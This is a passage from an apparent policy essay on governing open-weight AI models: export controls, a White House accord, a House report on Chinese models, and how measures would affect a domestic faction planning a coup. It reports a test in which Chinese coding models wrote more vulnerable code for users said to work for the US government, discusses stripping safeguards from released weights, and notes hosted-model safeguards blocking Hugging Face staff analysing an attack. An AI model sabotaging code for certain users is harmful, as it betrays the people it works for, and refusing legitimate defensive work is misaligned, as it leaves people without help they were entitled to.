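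A separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does include companies that publish weights. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. No Chinese developer has signed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor might catch a dangerous open-weight model before a signatory releases it, but after release the company's internal controls can't control copies of the model.

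### Where export controls can still work

Export controls, which require a company to get a licence before supplying certain technology to foreigners, are a more forceful tool. According to Lawfare, the June order to Anthropic was the first time the United States had applied them to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. The order, an unpublished letter, required a licence before any foreign person could use the two models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

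Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The route from a developer to a user suggests where those might be:

- *The developer.* Until publication, one company holds the files, and its government can forbid it to post them.
- *The hosted service.* A provider can turn away customers, as Anthropic did.
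- *The computing power.* A government can control who buys accelerators and who rents them. In November the Commerce Department announced an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

US policy has tended not to restrict open model weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 export framework explicitly limited its new controls on weights to closed models, according to the legal journal Just Security.

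China may be stricter. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes draft rules that would restrict the export of certain large models. The technical thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A model like Mistral Large 4, which uses 52 billion parameters per token, would have to train on about 320 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is probably far more than any open-weight model has used, so the rules would affect today's leading releases mainly if a high ranking alone is enough.

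The Chinese rules would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces, so a developer could sell access to its best model abroad while keeping the weights at home. Plotters in other countries would have weaker models to download, but a Chinese faction might be no worse off, because an export rule needn't restrict distribution inside China.

### The House report and the disclosure proposal

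Congress has worried more about economic and technical dependence on China than about misuse by insiders. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China began a joint investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). The two committees published their report on 20 November.

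Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports 12 recommendations. The two chairmen want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. An order already bans DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The committees also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to leading US models for training.

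The committees have better evidence of how widely companies use Chinese models than of the harm this does. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60 per cent of its American requests, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could greatly understate total use, because OpenRouter has no record of copies on private machines. A government that can't count the copies businesses use openly would have even more trouble counting the ones plotters hide.

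Uren finds the report's account of specific risks "a bit handwavy". The Manhattan Institute paper is more concrete, citing a June 2026 Booz Allen test in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. It also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. The Booz Allen result is a fair reason to keep such models away from government programmers, regardless of how serious the threat from factions is.

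A milder idea is to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, by making companies say which ones they use. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Treasury and White House officials have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to post this on their websites, though it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. One of the government's own websites reportedly used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

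### Which measures would reach a faction

Most of these measures concern foreign companies or foreign users. Their effect on a group inside the state is usually indirect.

| Measure | Effect on foreign competition or foreign users | Effect on a domestic faction |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built in before release | Little | Removing them takes time and skill, but they hardly limit ordinary planning |
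| White House testing, as reported | Little | None on copies while open-weight models are exempt |
| US export controls on hosted models | Keep foreigners from using the strongest US models | None intended, though the June order briefly cut off everybody |
| US controls on chips | Slow Chinese developers | May delay the next strong open-weight model, but leave accelerators already in the country |
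| China's draft export rules | Could keep the strongest Chinese weights from foreign users | Could weaken future copies outside China |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems | Reduces official dependence on China | Makes such a copy on an official machine a breach in itself |
| Disclosure by companies | Discourages the use of Chinese models | None, since plotters would not disclose anything |

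The ban on federal use of Chinese models may help more than its supporters intend, because an auditor who finds one on an official machine can ask questions without first proving a plot. This works only for official machines that someone inspects. A plotter could also switch to an American model, and better ones will be available if the committees' national programme succeeds.

Testing before release is the most promising of these measures against a faction, if the tests include open-weight models and evaluators try to remove the safeguards. The framework reportedly focuses on cybersecurity, so its tests would miss skill at political planning, but they would cover hacking, which is the ability most likely to get a plotter past the downstream controls.

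### What restriction would cost

A ban on American open releases would currently do almost nothing to stop a plotter, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 24 July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict such models. Three days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

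Restraint by Chinese developers would matter more. If they stopped publishing weights today and nobody else filled the gap, a plotter's best new option might be Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind closed models at release, compared with about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. A quorum rule could then keep new planning abilities from plotters for perhaps three months longer, though the Chinese weights already released would stay in circulation.

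Restriction would also make lawful users more dependent on a few vendors. The National Law Review article reports that at a summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". After the July attack on Hugging Face, safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the company's staff when they asked hosted models for help in analysing the attack, so they turned to GLM-5.2.

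A ban on open-weight models would raise costs for start-ups. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used such models in their products. It also questions how a ban would treat an American company's improved version of a Chinese model, and argues that governments should regulate conduct and not code. That approach is sensible for identifiable businesses, but a secret plot may become visible only when the troops move, which is too late for prosecution to prevent it. The chairmen behind the House report accept part of the commercial case. In their letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they recognized that open-weight models offer an alternative to relying on a few providers.

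For anyone worried about coups, the most serious drawback of release rules is that they give officials a say in who gets powerful AI. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can help prevent top-down control over access to information and services. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of US politics, gives a hypothetical example in which an administration uses secret rules to call the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and give it the newest models before an election, while denying them to the Democrats. A release rule could thus create the exclusive access that a head of state would need for a coup.

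The Center proposes sharing the decision among the branches of government. The executive could temporarily restrict a model, including an open-weight one, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This would be close to a quorum rule for release decisions, and it would restrain the people best placed to abuse those decisions.

### Scheduled releases after independent evaluation

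The leading US developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let competitors cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute paper proposes that, in exchange, any company using the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

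The paper argues that regular American releases would give users a reason to leave Chinese models, which now win largely on price. The American models would have to be strong enough to compete and safe enough to release, without exposing the companies' most valuable work. The institute believes such models exist but concedes that the range may be narrow. That range could shrink as open-weight models improve, since a model that beats the latest Chinese one at programming may also be good at hacking.

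The proposal has mixed effects on a quorum rule. An independent evaluator could check what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals, which is the right question to ask about a future copy. An army could also use a published timetable to estimate roughly when its rule will stop withholding a given kind of advice, and strengthen the controls on its data and networks before then. But if the schedule achieves its main purpose, American open-weight models will overtake the Chinese ones, and plotters will be able to download them too.
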